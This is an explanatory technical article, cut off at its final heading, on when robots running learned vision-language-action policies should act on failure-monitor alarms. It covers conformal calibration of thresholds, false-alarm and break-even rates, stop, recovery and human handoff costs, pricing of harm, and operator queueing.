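# The costs of acting on robot failure alarms: stopping, recovering and calling a human

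## What a failure alarm is and what a robot can do when one sounds

A robot failure alarm signals that the robot's task seems to be going wrong. Industrial machines have long had simple versions, such as a torque limit that trips when an arm pushes too hard. The newer alarms are for robots run by a learned policy, a program trained on examples to turn camera images and other inputs into movements. The largest of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, reports success rates of 80 to 90% on tasks seen in training and 30 to 60% on unfamiliar ones. Designers cannot list in advance every way such a policy can fail, so they add a monitor, a second program that runs alongside the policy and estimates whether the current attempt is failing.

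A failure alarm is useful only if something acts on it. The robot can stop, try to recover automatically, or call a human, and each of these takes time, machinery or somebody's attention. Some alarms also interrupt attempts that were going well. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates a monitor together with the response it triggers. Even when an alarm is accurate, intervening can be a mistake if the alarm comes late, if the response takes too much time, machinery or attention, or if the robot rarely fails when left alone.

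### From camera image to alarm

Suppose a robot arm is told to "put the cup on the shelf". One attempt, from the start to success, failure or timeout, is called an episode. The policy plans a short sequence of actions at a time. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran a VLA called π0 in simulation. The model predicted 50 future actions, the arm carried out the first five, and the model then predicted 50 more from new images. Each action was a set of seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

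At each of these steps the monitor computes a failure score, a single number that should rise as the episode goes wrong. The *SAFE* detector computes it with a small neural network that reads the VLA's internal activations. The network is trained on past episodes labeled only as successes or failures, and it adds less than a millisecond per step. STAC, a detector described in Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses the policy's outputs instead. Consecutive plans overlap in time, and STAC adds up the disagreements between them over the episode, because a policy that keeps changing its plan for the next second (left of the cup, right of the cup, left again) is probably in trouble. Agia also gives a general-purpose vision-language model video of the episode and asks it about the robot's progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is tolerable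 when an arm has stalled but too slow when a cup is tipping over.

Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre short of the cup. *SAFE* includes simulated episodes like this, in which the arm misses the grasp but continues with the placing motion. The monitor's score climbs over the next few steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm can come too early or too late. Ma and colleagues marked frame by frame where each failure began, and they give examples of both errors from the older detector.

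### Setting the threshold

If the alarm threshold is too low, the monitor interrupts episodes that would have succeeded, while with a threshold that is too high, the robot may drop the cup before the alarm sounds. Many recent monitors set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out successful episodes to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen level.

Suppose the engineers want that level, usually written α, to be 5%. They run the arm until they have 99 successful cup placements that were not used to train the monitor, and record the highest score at any step of each placement. They sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold, because ⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)⌉ = 95, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th score is 0.62, any later score above 0.62 raises an alarm.

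If a new successful episode resembles the other 99, its maximum score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it lands above the 95th of the old maxima, which is five places out of 100. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives this argument for the rule and adds that rounding can make the rule slightly too cautious, by less than 1/(n + 1) for n calibration episodes. The argument holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how well the monitor detects failures.

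The 5% applies to a whole episode because the engineers keep only each episode's maximum score. If they had instead chosen a threshold that 5% of individual scores exceed, 64% of good episodes with 20 independent steps would contain at least one alarm. Real scores are correlated from step to step, so the true figure would be lower. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), treating the time steps separately also makes the monitor more sensitive and increases false alarms.

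The simplest threshold is constant, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). *SAFE* and its successors let the threshold change over the episode. It follows the average score curve of the successful calibration episodes, with a margin based on their spread, and a conformal quantile sets its height. A changing threshold suits scores that build up even in successful episodes, because a constant threshold high enough for the end of such an episode would catch very few failures near the beginning.

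A 5% level also requires at least 19 successful episodes, because ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, and with 19 the threshold is the highest maximum on record. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) reports this set-up, with 19 successful episodes per task. With ten, one new success in eleven, or about 9%, will exceed even the highest maximum. Agia had ten episodes for a chair-pushing robot, with a target of 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a monitor that skips the small-sample correction (the "+ 1" above), so it treats its level as approximate.

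### What the 5% covers

The guarantee is only that a new successful episode from the same conditions triggers an alarm with probability at most 5%, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected.

"Averaged" matters because the engineers have only one calibration set, which may be a lucky or an unlucky one. Agia points out that the bound need not hold for any particular set. The spread can be calculated when scores have no ties. With 99 episodes, nine in ten calibration sets give a false-alarm rate between about 2% and 9%. With 19 episodes, one in twenty gives a rate of nearly 15% or higher.

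"The same conditions" refers to the technical assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new episode in among the old ones should make no statistical difference. Robots at work routinely violate this assumption. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as causes, and *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds clutter, lighting and reworded instructions. Calibrated rates therefore drift in use. On unfamiliar tasks, for example, the *SAFE* detector exceeded its nominal level on three of five benchmarks.

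The guarantee also covers only successful episodes, so it doesn't indicate how many failures the monitor will catch. A device that ignored the cameras and sounded at random in one episode out of twenty would meet the 5% level but would catch only one failure in twenty. Serious monitors do much better, though their detection rates vary with the kind of failure. In Agia's simulations, STAC detected only 44% of the failures in which the arm moved steadily but did the wrong thing. Bounding the number of misses would require failed episodes for calibration, and the method is appealing because it doesn't need them.

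The guarantee also doesn't cover harm. An arm that knocks over a glass on its way to shelving the cup is usually still labeled a success. Nor does the 5% determine whether anyone should act on an alarm, because its derivation doesn't include any costs.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Three quantities describe how a monitor performs on a given workload. The failure prevalence p is the share of episodes that fail if nobody intervenes. The detection rate d is the share of those episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate f is the share of otherwise successful episodes in which it raises one. The counts below are for 1,000 cup episodes with p = 10%, d = 80% and f = 5%, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

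| | Episode would have failed (p) | Episode would have succeeded (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Detected failure, share d: 80 | False alarm, share f: 45 |
| **No alarm** | Miss, share 1 − d: 20 | Correct silence, share 1 − f: 855 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 |

The monitor raises 125 alarms, and 45 of them (36%) are false. If the policy improves until only 2% of episodes fail, with d and f unchanged, the monitor raises 65 alarms per 1,000 episodes, and 49 of them (about three in four) are false. So a 5% level does not mean that 95% of alarms are right, although the wording in this literature sometimes suggests it does. For example, *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α.

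Published test sets can hide the effect, because researchers choose the mix of episodes. The surgical-robot evaluation contains 320 failed episodes and 80 successful ones. With d and f as above, fewer than 2% of the alarms on such a set would be false. Prevalence has to be measured on the job the robot will do. It also depends heavily on the policy, since three VLAs in *SAFE* failed in 15%, 40% and 46% of episodes on the same standard simulated suite of ten household-style tasks.

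The column headings also depend on how an episode would have ended without interruption. Once a robot acts on its alarms, nobody sees that outcome for the episodes it stops, and the log doesn't distinguish those that would have failed from those that would have succeeded. Measuring f and d properly requires letting some episodes continue after an alarm, or replaying them in a simulator. The table also leaves out timing. The usual scoring counts an alarm one second before timeout as a detection, the same as one raised when the gripper missed the cup.

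### Why more detectors mean more false alarms

No single score catches every failure, so one option is to run several detectors and act when any of them sounds. If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate can reach 2α in the worst case, when their false alarms fall on different episodes. *ReAP* (2026) gives this bound for its own two-part monitor. With five detectors at 5% each, the combined rate could be as high as 25%. Engineers can keep it to 5% by calibrating each detector to 1%, but that raises every threshold, and the remaining alarms tend to come later.

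In Agia's simulated box-closing task, STAC alone detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. The video check alone detected 77%, with false alarms in 9%. Responding to an alarm from either one raised detection to 100% and false alarms to 13%, close to the 15% expected if the two never raised a false alarm on the same run. Agia justifies combining them this way because they are designed to catch different kinds of failure and run at different speeds, and because there is no principled way to weight one against the other without failure data.

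The alternative is to raise an alarm only when both detectors sound. The pair then keeps the false-alarm bound of each detector alone, but misses any failure that only one of them detects. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, the monitor caught every failure under the "either" rule but very often raised false alarms, while the "both" rule caught 91% of failures with far fewer false alarms. Which rule is better depends on what happens after an alarm.

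### Stopping

The simplest response is to stop the episode. Usually the cup is then put back where it started (a reset) and the robot tries again. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a stop loses the time already spent and requires a reset and a whole new attempt, which may itself fail. It saves the time that a doomed episode would have wasted before its timeout. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) adds a benefit that is harder to quantify, which is that stopping can prevent a failing robot from damaging itself and its surroundings. A stop after a false alarm has all of the drawbacks and neither benefit.

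Engineers distinguish stops by what happens to the power. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest as friction and its brakes allow.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to rest under control and leaves the power on, so that the motors can hold position.

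An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A learned failure monitor would not normally trigger the emergency-stop circuit, which depends on separate safety-rated hardware. For an arm that may have missed a cup, a controlled category 2 pause is the natural choice, because the arm can resume from it.

For road vehicles, SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The standard allows a vehicle to reach this state by stopping in its own lane or by leaving traffic first.

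All of these definitions treat standing still as the safe state, and for an arm bolted to a bench it mostly is. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If its power is cut, it falls, possibly onto someone, and freezing its joints in mid-stride is hardly better. A suction gripper that loses power may drop what it carries, and an arm that locks in place while pressing on a person's hand keeps pressing. A stationary car in a moving lane is an obstacle, and driverless taxis have blocked streets this way. A safe stop therefore has to be designed for the particular robot and the moment, and the alarm must come early enough for the robot to first put down anything it is holding, such as a cup.

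### Recovering

Recovery is an automatic attempt to rescue the current episode. It takes robot time and engineering effort but doesn't need a human. Recovery options differ in what they change.

The smallest change is to retry, with the same policy reaching for the cup again from wherever the arm now is. This helps when the miss was bad luck, but does little when the policy has located the cup incorrectly, since the same input will tend to produce the same error.

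Backing up moves the robot to a better starting position before the policy resumes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed script. The arm freezes for 8 time steps, retracts for 8 and settles for 4. If the gripper was commanded to close, the arm also lowers for 6 steps and the gripper releases for 4 before the arm retracts. The script therefore takes 20 or 30 steps of an episode limited to 220. More elaborate methods steer the robot back to a state that an earlier check had found safe. Both approaches return only the robot to an earlier position, so a cup that has rolled under the table stays there.

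Switching policy means that a different program, typically a larger and more capable one, controls the robot for the rest of the episode. This can fix errors that the first policy would repeat indefinitely. It requires a second policy and the computing power to run it, and that policy has to start from whatever situation the first one left, however bad.

A recovery attempt can also do harm. After a false alarm, the script above makes the arm lower and release a cup it was carrying properly, perhaps halfway to the shelf. The policy may pick the cup up again, but it has fewer steps left to finish the task.

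### Calling a human

A handoff passes a decision, or direct control, to a person. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere supplies information or advice while the robot keeps control. For example, the operator looks at the camera image and marks which object is the cup or confirms that the shelf is clear, and the policy then continues. In teleoperation, the person controls the arm directly, through a joystick or a matching pair of handles, until the cup is on the shelf. SAE J3016 makes the same distinction for vehicles, between remote assistance and remote driving.

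Assistance may take a few seconds of an operator's time, and it works over a slow connection because the robot handles the motion. Teleoperation requires one operator per robot for the whole job. It also requires trained operators and suitable controls, and any connection delay makes it harder because the operator is reacting to outdated images. However, a teleoperator can finish tasks that the policy could not complete with any advice. In both cases, the operator first has to work out what happened, usually from a few camera views.

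While it waits for a human, the robot has to stay in a state it can safely hold, so nearly every handoff includes some kind of stop. This stop has the same complications as any other for robots that are walking, holding a load or driving in traffic. The length of the wait depends on how many other robots have raised alarms at the same time.

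## Decision theory: when acting on an alarm costs less than carrying on

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the probability that the attempt is failing, times the loss that acting avoids, exceeds the probability that the attempt is going well, times the loss from interrupting it. Statisticians worked out versions of this rule for recognition machines decades before robots had learned policies. For a robot that stops and resets, the rule gives a break-even false-alarm rate, f*, above which acting on alarms has a higher expected loss than ignoring them. In the best-documented robot example, f* is about 1%, well below the usual 5% target.

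### The reject option

A machine that reads printed characters can reject a smudged one and leave it to a clerk. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys programs that abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Chow (1957) treated abstaining as a matter of cost, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Under what is now called Chow's rule, the program rejects a case whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. The program answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. It doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because both are above the 0.8 threshold.

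For a robot, carrying on corresponds to answering and stopping to rejecting. Suppose a failure left to run wastes ten minutes, while stopping loses two minutes whether or not the attempt would have failed. Under Chow's rule, the robot should then stop when the probability of failure exceeds 20%. At 20%, stopping saves eight minutes in one case out of five and wastes two minutes in each of the other four, so the gains and losses cancel.

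*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) extends the rule to any table of costs. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. A bank may reasonably refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a robot may reasonably continue an attempt that is probably failing if stopping would save very little.

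Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. One widely used set of loan data came with a cost table in which turning down an applicant cost 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if they would have repaid. But the bank's cash is the same in both cases, because it made no loan. Likewise, a robot that stops at step 60 has used 60 steps and needs a reset and a new attempt, whether or not the old attempt would have succeeded. Only the cost of carrying on depends on how that attempt would have ended. A true alarm brings the reset forward rather than saving one, because the robot would have to reset after the failure anyway.

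Chow's rule requires a probability, but most robot monitors produce only a score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Such errors are especially likely in novel cases, such as a glass cup when all the training cups were ceramic, because the program has little experience to base an estimate on. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish these from ambiguous cases, such as two similar cups side by side, where the program has seen plenty of similar scenes and still can't tell which answer is right. A simpler approach is to treat all alarms from a monitor alike and record, over many episodes, how many were true and how much time the true and false alarms each saved or lost.

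### Deriving the break-even rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues take this approach for stop-and-reset. They measure every cost in resets, so one reset costs 1, and each time step of robot operation costs a small amount c. After every failure or stop, the robot resets and tries again until an attempt succeeds. C_never is the average cost of completing a task if the robot ignores all alarms, including the failed attempts and the resets after them.

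A true alarm sounds at step t_d of an attempt that would otherwise have run until it timed out at step T_f. The robot resets and tries again either way, so the alarm saves only the remaining steps, worth c × (T_f − t_d). True alarms occur in a fraction p × d of all attempts.

A false alarm sounds at step t_fa of an attempt that would have succeeded at step T_s. The robot now pays for a reset and then has to complete the task from the beginning, at an average cost of C_never. It does avoid the T_s − t_fa steps that the interrupted attempt still had to run. The reset minus those steps is

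Δ = 1 − c × (T_s − t_fa)

so a false alarm costs Δ + C_never in total. This happens in a share (1 − p) × f of attempts. Stopping breaks even when the savings equal the losses:

p × d × c × (T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f* × (Δ + C_never)

Dividing both sides gives the break-even rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

The derivation uses C_never for the new attempt after a false alarm, although the monitor also runs during that attempt. This makes no difference at the break-even point, where completing a task costs the same with or without the monitor.

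### One monitor, worked through

The worked case uses OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with disturbances such as sensor noise. A simple monitor counts the checkpoints since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between consecutive checkpoints, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, then measured the monitor on separate simulated episodes.

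| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail if nobody intervenes | 13.72% |
| d | Share of failing attempts in which the alarm sounds | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one time step, in resets | 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of a true alarm | step 133 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| T_s | Average full length of the successful attempts that the monitor interrupts | 116 steps |
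| C_never | Cost per completed task when the robot ignores alarms | 0.2972 resets |

The value of c comes from an assumption that the median successful attempt, which takes 97 steps, costs a tenth as much as a reset. C_never is the cost of a successful attempt, about 0.10, plus the cost of the failures per success. There are 0.159 failures for every success (0.1372 / 0.8628), and each costs a reset plus 220 steps, or 1.227. C_never is therefore 0.10 + 0.159 × 1.227, or about 0.30.

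A true alarm saves 220 − 133 = 87 steps, worth 0.0897 resets. For a false alarm, Δ is 1 − 0.00103 × 54.1 = 0.944, and adding C_never brings the cost to 1.241 resets. The break-even rate is therefore

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 0.0101, or 1.01%.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would stop about 121 of the 137 that were going to fail and about 63 of the 863 that were going to succeed. Roughly two alarms in three would be true, but together they would save only as much time as about 11 resets take, while the false alarms would waste about 78 resets' worth. The net loss is about 67 resets over the 800 or so tasks completed, or 0.08 per task, which agrees with the excess cost of 0.0835 that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report.

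Stopping does worse than carrying on because one false alarm wastes as much time as 14 true alarms save. For the monitor to break even, about 93% of its alarms would have to be true. In Chow's terms, the robot should carry on unless the probability that the attempt is failing is at least 93%. Part of the problem is that the average true alarm comes when 60% of the failing attempt has already run. But earlier alarms alone would not be enough. Even a detector that caught every failure at step zero would have to keep its false-alarm rate to about 2.8 to 3.3% to break even on this workload, because it could save at most 220 steps per failure, which is less than a quarter of the time a reset takes.

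The result depends on the cost of a reset relative to the cost of robot time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues repeated the calculation with the median successful attempt worth half a reset instead of a tenth, and stopping still lost 0.055 resets per task. Solving the formula for break-even at 7.25% gives a successful attempt worth about 1.3 resets. That could be realistic for a robot that does long assembly jobs and clears its own bench in seconds, but not for one that needs a technician to walk over and put the cup back.

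The model also treats each new attempt as a random draw from the whole workload. In practice, a robot often retries the same scene, and a scene in which it was about to succeed is probably an easy one. If the retry after a false alarm always succeeded, f* would rise only to 1.2%. If the robot calls a human instead of resetting, the 1 in the formula becomes the operator's time plus the robot's waiting time.

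π0.5, another VLA in the same experiments, failed in 11.4% of attempts. There the monitor caught only 52% of the failures, which lowers f* to 0.45%, against an actual false-alarm rate of 7.04%.

### Better policies leave less room for false alarms

As a policy improves, there are fewer failures to catch and more successful attempts that false alarms could interrupt. The table below applies the formula to the OpenVLA-OFT case at different failure rates. It keeps the detection rate, alarm times and attempt lengths the same, recomputes C_never for each row, and assumes that the monitor meets a 5% false-alarm rate. Only the break-even rate for 13.7% is published.

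| Failure prevalence p | Share of alarms that are true at f = 5% | Share needed to break even | Break-even rate f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 96% | 3.5% |
| 34% | 90% | 95% | 2.4% |
| 13.7% | 74% | 93% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 48% | 93% | 0.37% |
| 2% | 26% | 92% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | 0.08% |

As the policy improves, the share of alarms that must be true to break even hardly changes, because it depends mostly on how much time a true alarm saves and a false alarm wastes. But the share of the monitor's alarms that are true drops quickly. With these inputs, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would break even only if the policy failed in about three out of four attempts. An ideal detector with the same false-alarm rate would need the policy to fail in about 24% of attempts. A fixed 5% target therefore gets harder to justify as the policy improves, at least if the response is a stop and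 the only benefit is saved time.

An engineer can't simply set the monitor's false-alarm rate to f*, because raising the alarm threshold means catching fewer failures and catching them later, which lowers f*. Conformal calibration also needs more data at lower false-alarm rates. It takes at least 19 successful episodes for a 5% rate, 99 for 1% and 666 for 0.15%.

The table also assumes that a better policy fails in the same way as a worse one, only less often. The remaining failures might be subtler, which would make d smaller, or they might show earlier. The inputs also differ between monitors. A monitor modelled on *SAFE* did reduce costs, by 0.043 resets per task, on a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had deliberately weakened until it failed 34% of the time.

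Prevalence matters in much the same way when the alarm triggers a recovery attempt. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied software agents built on language models. A critic program watches each run and, if it predicts failure, either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. Let r be the share of failing runs that this rescues and q the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate rises when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × q, or equivalently when

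p > q / (r + q).

The critic was accurate, scoring the failing run above the successful one in about 94% of pairs. Yet on a question-answering benchmark where the agents failed 30 to 43% of the time, none of the interventions raised any agent's success rate, and one agent's fell by about 26 percentage points. On simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. A pilot with 50 tasks put r at about 12% and q at about 56%, which gave a threshold of 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that, so intervening should have helped, and in the clearest result on the full set of 202 tasks it raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The 56% is a rough estimate, since an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only about five of 50 tasks, and q is measured on those successes.

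For a robot that fails in 13.7% of attempts, the same condition requires r to be more than 6.3 times q. A recovery routine that spoils 5% of good attempts has to rescue at least 31% of bad ones to keep the success rate unchanged. The condition covers only the success rate, so it leaves out the time that recovery takes and the difference in severity between a broken plate and a timeout.

### When failures also do damage

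So far, the only consequences of a failure have been lost time and a reset. That fits the experiments behind the formula, where all 262 failures were simulated attempts that ran out of time. But a real arm that misses a cup may also knock it off the table.

Suppose every failure that runs to its end does damage worth H resets on average, and that stopping the attempt prevents the damage. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues don't include this term, so the results below are an extension of their formula with their inputs, not findings of theirs. A true alarm now saves c × (T_f − t_d) + H. C_never also rises, because a robot that ignores its alarms suffers p / (1 − p) failures per completed task and pays H for each of them. The break-even rate becomes

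f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × [c × (T_f − t_d) + H] / (Δ + C_never + [p / (1 − p)] × H)

where C_never is still the old value, 0.2972. Setting f* to the actual 7.25% and solving for H gives 0.60. As a check, the top of the fraction is 0.159 × 0.879 × (0.0897 + 0.604) = 0.0970, the bottom is 1.241 + 0.159 × 0.604 = 1.337, and the ratio is 0.0725. Leaving out the increase in C_never would give 0.55, which is slightly too low.

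So the monitor that looked like a clear loss breaks even if the average failure does damage equivalent to about six-tenths of a reset. If a reset takes two minutes of somebody's time, a spill that takes about 72 seconds to wipe up would do that much damage. The case against acting on this monitor's alarms therefore depends heavily on assuming that failures are harmless.

The required damage is larger for weaker monitors and better policies. It is about 1.4 resets for π0.5, where the monitor caught only about half of the failures. It would be about 4.6 resets for OpenVLA-OFT if that policy failed in only 2% of attempts and everything else stayed the same.

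Stopping also prevents only damage that hasn't happened yet, so a stop at step 133 doesn't help if the cup hit the floor at step 60. If half of the damage happens before the alarm, the break-even value of H in the OpenVLA-OFT case rises from 0.6 to 1.3 resets. The calculation also assumes that the stop itself is harmless. If stopping can cause damage, as when an arm drops what it is carrying, that risk has to be counted for every alarm, true or false.

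### Putting a price on rare, severe harm

H is an average, so 0.6 could mean a small spill at every failure or damage worth 60 resets at one failure in a hundred. For minor damage, a company can estimate H from repair bills and refunds. Injuries are harder to price, but *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do it for a simulated robot that delivers food along city pavements.

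When the simulated robot hits a pedestrian, the study uses crash data to estimate the probability of each level of injury from the change in speed at impact. It multiplies each probability by the economic cost of that level and adjusts for the weight difference between the robot and the vehicle in the crash data. It also counts the cost of broken glass, mailboxes and other street property, of repairs, and of refunds for spoiled or late food. Pedestrian injuries were the largest operating cost for the seven navigation systems tested, at $9.30 to $29.89 per delivery run.

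All seven systems lost money. The system with the smallest loss, $15.75 per run, barely moved, timed out in 91% of runs and completed no delivery on time. The system with the most on-time deliveries, at 70%, lost $28.40 per run. At these prices, the cheapest option is to leave the robot parked. That conclusion is reasonable if the prices are right, but errors in the injury estimate can change whether the robot should move at all.

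Governments have official prices for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of preventing one expected death at $14.2 million in 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. Analysts use the figure to compare the cost of a regulation or investment with the small reductions in risk it brings to many people.

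We can apply that figure to the robot example if we suppose that a reset costs $1. The break-even H of 0.6 resets is then 60 cents per failure, which is the expected harm from a risk of one death in about 24 million failures. If a failure of this robot had a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and a stop would prevent the death, the expected harm would be $14.20 per failure, and acting on the alarms would be well worth it.

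Nobody can measure such a small probability by running a robot for a few weeks. After 300 real failures without a death, a standard 95% confidence limit still allows a death rate of up to 1% per failure, or $142,000 of expected harm each time. The data are therefore compatible with an H of nearly zero and with one so large that the robot should stop at even a slight chance of failure. Engineers have to narrow the range using other information, such as the arm's maximum force, the weight of what it carries and whether anyone can reach into its workspace. H may be close to the cost of repairs for a light arm behind a fence, but averaging past episodes can't determine it for a heavy mobile robot in a corridor.

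### When a constraint should replace the price

A company could set a limit on harm instead of putting a price on it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare the two approaches for programs with a reject option. They note that a rejection cost is difficult to set when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as injuries and minutes of delay. An alternative is to cap the average risk of accepted cases and have the program accept as many as it can within that cap. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts cases below some threshold of risk and rejects those above it.

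A cap on a fleet's average harm is therefore closer to a price on harm than it looks, because any cap the company chooses leads to a threshold that implies a price, even if nobody writes it down. The threshold for a single case can also be higher than the cap, because many safe cases pull the average down. A fleet could meet a limit of one injury per million attempts and still let a robot carry on in a few much more dangerous situations.

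A hard safety constraint applies to each situation separately. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that acceptable safety requires more than having a lower net risk than human drivers. Averages don't show who bears the risk or whether the company was negligent. One of their cases is a driverless taxi that struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A suitable constraint here would forbid a vehicle that has just hit someone from moving until it has located that person, however long it blocks traffic.

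A constraint like this is better when the possible harm is severe and its probability is so uncertain that the decision could go either way. It is also appropriate when the harm would affect bystanders who gain nothing from the robot's work, or when the law already forbids the action. For spills, scratches and lost time, a penalty works better, because a constraint against every possible spill would keep the robot from doing anything.

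The learned failure monitor is a poor tool for enforcing a hard constraint. The one in the worked example misses 12% of failures, or about 17 missed failures per 1,000 attempts. Force limits, speed limits and sensors that detect a person in the workspace don't depend on a policy's failure score, and engineers can test them separately. The constraint also has to cover the stop itself, because a taxi that halts to avoid a crash can block an ambulance, as Koopman and Widen point out. If such measures reliably prevent the severe harms, H has to cover only the minor damage that remains, which a company can estimate from its own records.

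## Queueing theory: how alarm rates become operator workload and lost output

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates how long a robot will wait for a human, given how often robots call, how long each call takes and how many operators there are. For a fleet of 100 robots whose alarms come independently, eight or nine operators keep the average wait to a few seconds. If one cause sets off many alarms together, robots can wait minutes for the same operators, even though the monitor still meets its 5% false-alarm level.

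### The offered load

If 100 robot arms each run 30 two-minute episodes an hour, together they run 3,000 episodes an hour. At the rates from the earlier table of outcomes (p = 10%, d = 80%, f = 5%), the monitor raises 375 alarms an hour, of which 240 are true and 135 are false.

If each alarm takes one minute of an operator's time, 375 alarms an hour are enough to keep 6.25 operators busy. This number is the offered load, a, which equals the number of alarms per hour divided by the number one operator can handle in an hour (375 / 60). False alarms account for 2.25 of the 6.25.

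*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) applies the same calculation to all driving in the United States. If every car drove itself and needed five minutes of remote help once every 397 hours, the country would need about 19,000 remote operators, including those off shift. The 397 hours come from Waymo's 2018 disengagement reports, which record how often the automated system stopped driving during testing. Goodall notes that disengagements only approximate requests for help, because test drivers initiated some of them.

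### How long a robot waits

Seven operators could in principle handle a load of 6.25. But alarms arrive irregularly, and an operator who is idle at one moment can't save that time for the next rush. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to set staffing, gives the probability that a request finds every operator busy. With m operators, it is

P = B / (S + B)

where B = (aᵐ / m!) × m / (m − a), and S is the sum of aⁱ / i! for i from 0 to m − 1. The average wait, counting requests that don't wait at all, is

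W = P × h / (m − a)

where h is the average time per request.

For eight operators, B is 57.75 × 8 / 1.75 = 264.0 and S is 367.2, so P is 264.0 / 631.2, or 42%. The average wait across all requests is 0.418 × 60 / 1.75 = 14.3 seconds. Robots that have to wait spend an average of 34 seconds in the queue. With ten operators, 13% of requests wait, and the average across all requests falls to 2.0 seconds.

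Goodall gives a typical call-centre target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Eight operators answer 77% of calls in that time, and nine answer 91%.

The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, where short calls are most common and a few last much longer. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the same distribution for remote supervisors of vehicles, but notes that real service rarely takes zero time. A standard approximation for other distributions multiplies the formula's wait by (1 + C²) / 2, where C is the standard deviation of the handling times divided by their mean. If every alarm took exactly a minute, C would be zero and the wait with eight operators would drop to about 7 seconds. With the same average workload, if most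 alarms took seconds but a few required long teleoperation, C might be 2 and the wait about 36 seconds.

Erlang C also assumes that the robot can wait for an operator. An arm holding a cup usually can, but a vehicle about to merge may not have time. The supervision model in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* therefore has no queue, and a request goes unanswered if every operator is busy. For the 100 robots, 14% of requests would go unanswered with eight operators and 5% with ten. Getting below 1% would take 13 operators.

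In both models, each operator handles one request at a time. Remote assistance might allow some overlap, since an operator can instruct one robot and turn to another while the first carries out the instruction. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared remote-control methods for automated vehicles at road works. Operators managed parallel requests within limits and were more satisfied with two than with one. They were alert and rested, so the result may not hold at the end of a shift.

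### From waiting time to lost episodes

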